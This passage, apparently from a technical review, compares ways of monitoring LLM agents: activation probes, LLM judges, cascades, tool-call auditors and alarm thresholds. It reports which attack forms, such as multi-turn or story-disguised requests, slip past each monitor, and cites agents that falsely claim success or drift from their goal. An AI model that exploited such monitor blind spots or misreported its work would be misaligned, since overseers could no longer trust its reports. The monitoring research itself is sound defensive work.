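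Equal scores don't show that a signal is redundant, however. *No Better Than Behavioral* calls the early movement of activations redundant because it predicted wandering no better than early tool entropy did. But two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different runs. If both scores follow normal distributions and have a correlation of ρ within each group, then averaging them gives

AUROC = Φ( z × √(2 / (1 + ρ)) )

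where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is the value at which Φ equals the AUROC of one score alone. For two signals at 0.69, as here, the average would score 0.76 if ρ = 0 and 0.72 if ρ = 0.5. It would stay at 0.69 only if ρ = 1. To show redundancy, the study would have to test the combination.

Combining signals helps most when they catch different kinds of failure, as Dubey's judge and step monitor did. Cho and colleagues grouped 1,666 failed SWE-agent runs by their activity patterns and found two clusters. In 44% of the runs the agent was stuck in an editing loop, and in the other 56% it stopped early, nearly always with a submission. The stuck runs were more than three times as long as the others. If one detector caught exactly the loops and another caught exactly the early exits, together they would catch every failure, while the independence formula predicts just 75%.

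The correlation between signals can also change during a run. *Explore-Consolidate Dynamics in Cross-Probe Coherence Separate Successful and Failed LLM Agent Trajectories* found that several probes on the same agent became less correlated while it explored and more correlated towards the end. An operator should therefore measure the correlation at the point in the run where the signals will be used.

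### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger monitor

An LLM judge costs too much to run on everything, so some systems call it only when a cheap monitor is uncertain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes one such system, which looks for messages in which a model's mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The cheap monitor was a probe on the activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training messages, and the test messages came from six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

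The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models, and it used about a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes messages, while the best language model detected 55%.

The cascade first ranks all messages by probe score and sends those closest to the median to the language model. If the operator can send 40% of the messages, these are the ones between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Each of these messages gets the average of its two scores, so one with 0.5 from the probe and 0.9 from the language model gets a final score of 0.7. All other messages keep the probe's score.

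This combination beat both the probe and the language model alone, except with the strongest language model. It did so even with a language model that was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors. Sending 40% of the messages to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending all of them. The strongest language model did not improve when paired with the probe, but the cascade came close to its accuracy with less compute.

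Centring the band on the median made sense because half of the test messages were high-stakes. If only 5% of an agent's runs fail, the median run is an ordinary success and the doubtful cases probably lie near the 95th percentile, so an operator would have to move the band there.

Google's cascade sets its band directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes monitors that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The cascade has two thresholds:

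- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it counts as an attack.
- In between, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, and the researchers found the best operating point on the test data, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

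The share of attacks that each monitor missed indicates why the pairing might help.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single short request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversation that turns malicious over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

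Neither study tested its cascade on failing agents. A cascade that forwards only uncertain cases would rarely send a wandering run to the judge, because the probe confidently scores such runs as successes. To catch these failures, the operator should forward runs in which two low-compute signals disagree, such as a high probe score with low tool entropy. The judge also has to be good at the task, and the judges that Advani tested on false successes were not.

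### Scores that point the wrong way

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, studied how to combine several scores for a single tool call. Their method works for agents behind a commercial interface. A small open model, the auditor, reads the conversation, the tool's description and the call that the agent is about to make. Its token probabilities then provide up to four scores:

- **Verdict:** the probability that the auditor answers "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.
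- **Argument likelihood:** how probable the auditor finds the values in the call.
- **Support from the request:** log P(values | full context) − log P(values | context without the request).
- **Tool choice:** whether the auditor prefers the chosen tool to similar ones.

The third score corrects for values that are likely in any conversation. Suppose the auditor gives a cabin class of "economy" a probability of 0.6 with the customer's request and 0.5 without it. The score is log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18, so the request adds little support. A travel date whose probability is 0.5 with the request and 0.001 without it scores 6.2.

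The best score depends on the kind of error. The table shows AUROC for predicting whether a call is correct, using Qwen3-32B as the auditor.

| Test set | Verdict | Argument likelihood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL long | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.700 |
| Parallel calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.695 |
| NESTFUL (nested calls) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Required parameter missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.697 |

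Combining the two scores helped when they made different errors, and their correlation was at most 0.36. On BFCL long, where the verdict was clearly the better score, adding the weaker one made the result slightly worse. Adding a third score can also hurt. On NESTFUL, adding support from the request lowered the result from 0.655 to 0.625.

Argument likelihood was sometimes higher for wrong calls than for right ones. This happens when the most natural value is incorrect. For example, if a customer wants a refund on an old card and the agent uses the default card instead, the auditor may assign the default card a higher likelihood. Reversing the sign of a score with an AUROC of 0.35 raises its AUROC to 0.65, but averaging the score in without reversing it can push the combination below chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore used separate labelled data to set each score's sign. They warn that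 a sign learned on one kind of task may be wrong on another.

An operator who doesn't know which errors to expect is safer combining scores than relying on one. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each policy fell short of the best available score on each test set. The largest shortfall was 0.019 for the combination and 0.17 to 0.18 for a policy that always used one score. A shortfall that small seems to depend on training the combination, though. A simple average scored only about 0.62 on calls with a missing parameter, which would be a shortfall of nearly 0.08.

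When two auditor models from different developers scored the same calls, the gap between their scores also predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. None of these scores covers a call that the agent never makes, and Zhao and colleagues report that the method fails on tau2-bench for this reason.

They also tried returning the combined score to the agent with each tool result. Task success rose from 39.9% to 51.8% on command-line tasks and from 59.5% to 73.1% on AppWorld. A random number in place of the score helped significantly less on the command-line tasks but just as much on AppWorld, so the agent gained nothing from the score itself on AppWorld. Mistakes on AppWorld usually produce an error message, whereas half of the wrong command-line steps produced none. The score was therefore useful where the agent had no other sign of trouble.

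### What a disagreement may mean

An operator can use a likelihood ratio to judge how much to worry, but not to identify what went wrong. Most patterns of disagreement have at least two plausible explanations. In the table, an asterisk marks an explanation inferred from separate experiments, none of which examined runs with that exact pattern.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Evidence | Check that would decide |
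|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success, but activations look abnormal | A silent failure, or a sound run that is long or unusual* | Naagarajan and Streif: AUROC of 0.624 for failures without a tool error, and part of the overall signal was length | Compare the database with the agent's claims |
| The probe scores the work as done, but tool calls repeat | Good work not submitted, wrong work, or careful testing* | *Modality Matters*: about half of the wandering runs solved the task after an interruption | Test the current patch |
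| The agent reports success, but the log shows no change to any record | A false success, or a task that needed no change* | Advani: 45% of failed airline runs were false successes. Zhu and colleagues: an agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks | Compare the final state with the request |
| The step monitor raises an alarm, but the LLM judge does not | A corrupted tool result*, or a monitor calibrated on another agent* | Dubey: the judge caught 18% of corrupted context, and the monitor was near chance on an unfamiliar agent | Repeat the call or use a second source |
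| The judge reports goal drift, but the step monitor is quiet | Slow drift*, or a mistaken judge* | Dubey: the judge caught all 21 cases of drift, while step monitors missed slow drift | Compare recent steps with the original request |
| A probe detects an error in the context, but the answer looks normal | The model corrected the error*, or the answer depends on it | Goel and colleagues: the probe found planted errors but could not predict which ones spoiled the answer | Recompute the answer from the correct values |
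| Activations predict failure early, but actions look normal | A hard task*, or a run that is starting to fail* | *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*: probes scored about 0.51 within tasks | Look at other attempts at the same task |

Several of these checks are simple programs. An operator who can run them on every task should do so and needn't weigh the signals. Disagreement between signals becomes valuable when the deciding check is slow or requires a person, because it can narrow down which runs to examine.

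### When agreement misleads

Signals that agree can all be wrong together. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied this with repeated runs of one agent. Llama-3.1-70B answered each of 100 HotpotQA questions ten times with the help of search tools. At each step, Mehta and Datta took the residual-stream vector h at the last token and computed the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

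similarity = average of (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ × ‖hⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The paper compared it with how much the number of steps varied between runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this measure, runs of 5 and 25 steps vary much more than runs of 12 and 13 steps.

Mehta and Datta tested 55 combinations of step and layer and found that higher similarity went with more stable behaviour at step 4 and layer 40 (r = −0.35). The correlation remained significant after correction for the 55 tests, and similar associations appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

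Overlap in the retrieved text explained much of the correlation between activations and stability. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, so their activations and behaviour should be similar too. The overlap predicted stability better than the activations did (r = −0.63). After controlling for it, the correlation between activations and stability was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

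Similarity also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 on 21 questions where it mostly gave the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. An operator who took agreement between runs as confirmation would accept those wrong answers. Making the agent more consistent didn't help accuracy much. A prompt to commit to one strategy reduced variation by 28% compared with a neutral prompt of the same length, but accuracy was 90.8% with the strategy prompt, 90.2% with the neutral prompt and 92.3% with neither prompt.

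The problem also affects monitors that only compare outputs. Zhao and colleagues sampled each tool call five times and used the agreement between samples as a confidence score. Two commercial models repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, and the score's AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.62.

Mehta and Datta suggest using similarity to decide where more sampling is worthwhile. The first steps of three runs predicted whether behaviour on a question would vary, with an average AUROC of 0.81. A separate check still has to establish whether the answer is correct.

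### Turning scores into alarms

A second signal is useful only if it can change what the operator does. Suppose a human review costs $1 and finding a wandering run saves $10. A review then pays off when the chance of wandering is above 10%. In the example of 1,000 runs, that chance is 56% when both detectors raise an alarm, 22% when only the tool-entropy detector does, and at most 5% otherwise. This operator would review every run with a tool-entropy alarm and no others, so cross-layer disagreement never changes the decision. An operator who stops runs automatically might require a chance above 50%. The second detector then matters, because only runs with both alarms qualify.

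If either detector can raise an alarm by itself, the combined false alarm rate is higher than either detector's own rate. In the example, false alarm rates of 5% and 30% combine to give 33.5%. It is usually simpler to combine the scores first and set one threshold on the result.

The benefit of combining monitors can be very different at a strict threshold than when measured by AUROC. Gao compared text monitors, activation monitors and combinations of the two, using thresholds set in advance to allow at most 5% false alarms.

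| Target | AUROC, text | AUROC, both | Detected, text | Detected, activations | Detected, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Coming refusal | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Agent follows planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

On high-stakes messages, adding activations raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). When false alarms were limited to 10%, the gain in detection shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. For planted instructions, the combination had no advantage at either false-alarm limit.

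To set a threshold, Gao ranks the highest scores of m harmless cases and raises an alarm only above the r-th highest. The same kind of bound that the abort cascade used for recall then gives a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence. With 100 harmless cases, the second-highest score guarantees a rate below 4.7%, and the fifth-highest a rate below 8.9%. Even the highest score guarantees a rate of α only if

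m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This requires 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit and 29 for 10%. Vicentino's 40 successful runs are therefore too few to guarantee 5%, however good the detector is. Naagarajan and Streif's 64 successful runs are enough for 10%, but the threshold would have to be the third-highest score instead of roughly the seventh-highest, so the detector would catch fewer failures.

Gao's procedure raises no alarms if there are too few cases to set the threshold. This happened with a browser agent working in customer-management software. The activation monitor predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent groups of successful runs were available to set its threshold. Its false-alarm rate was zero because it raised no alarms at all.

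The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from those used to set the threshold. For planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with activations and 20.0% with the combination. With 75 harmless test cases, chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% only about 0.2% of the time. At the 5% limit, all of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where the rate was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall. Operators should therefore check the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of task.
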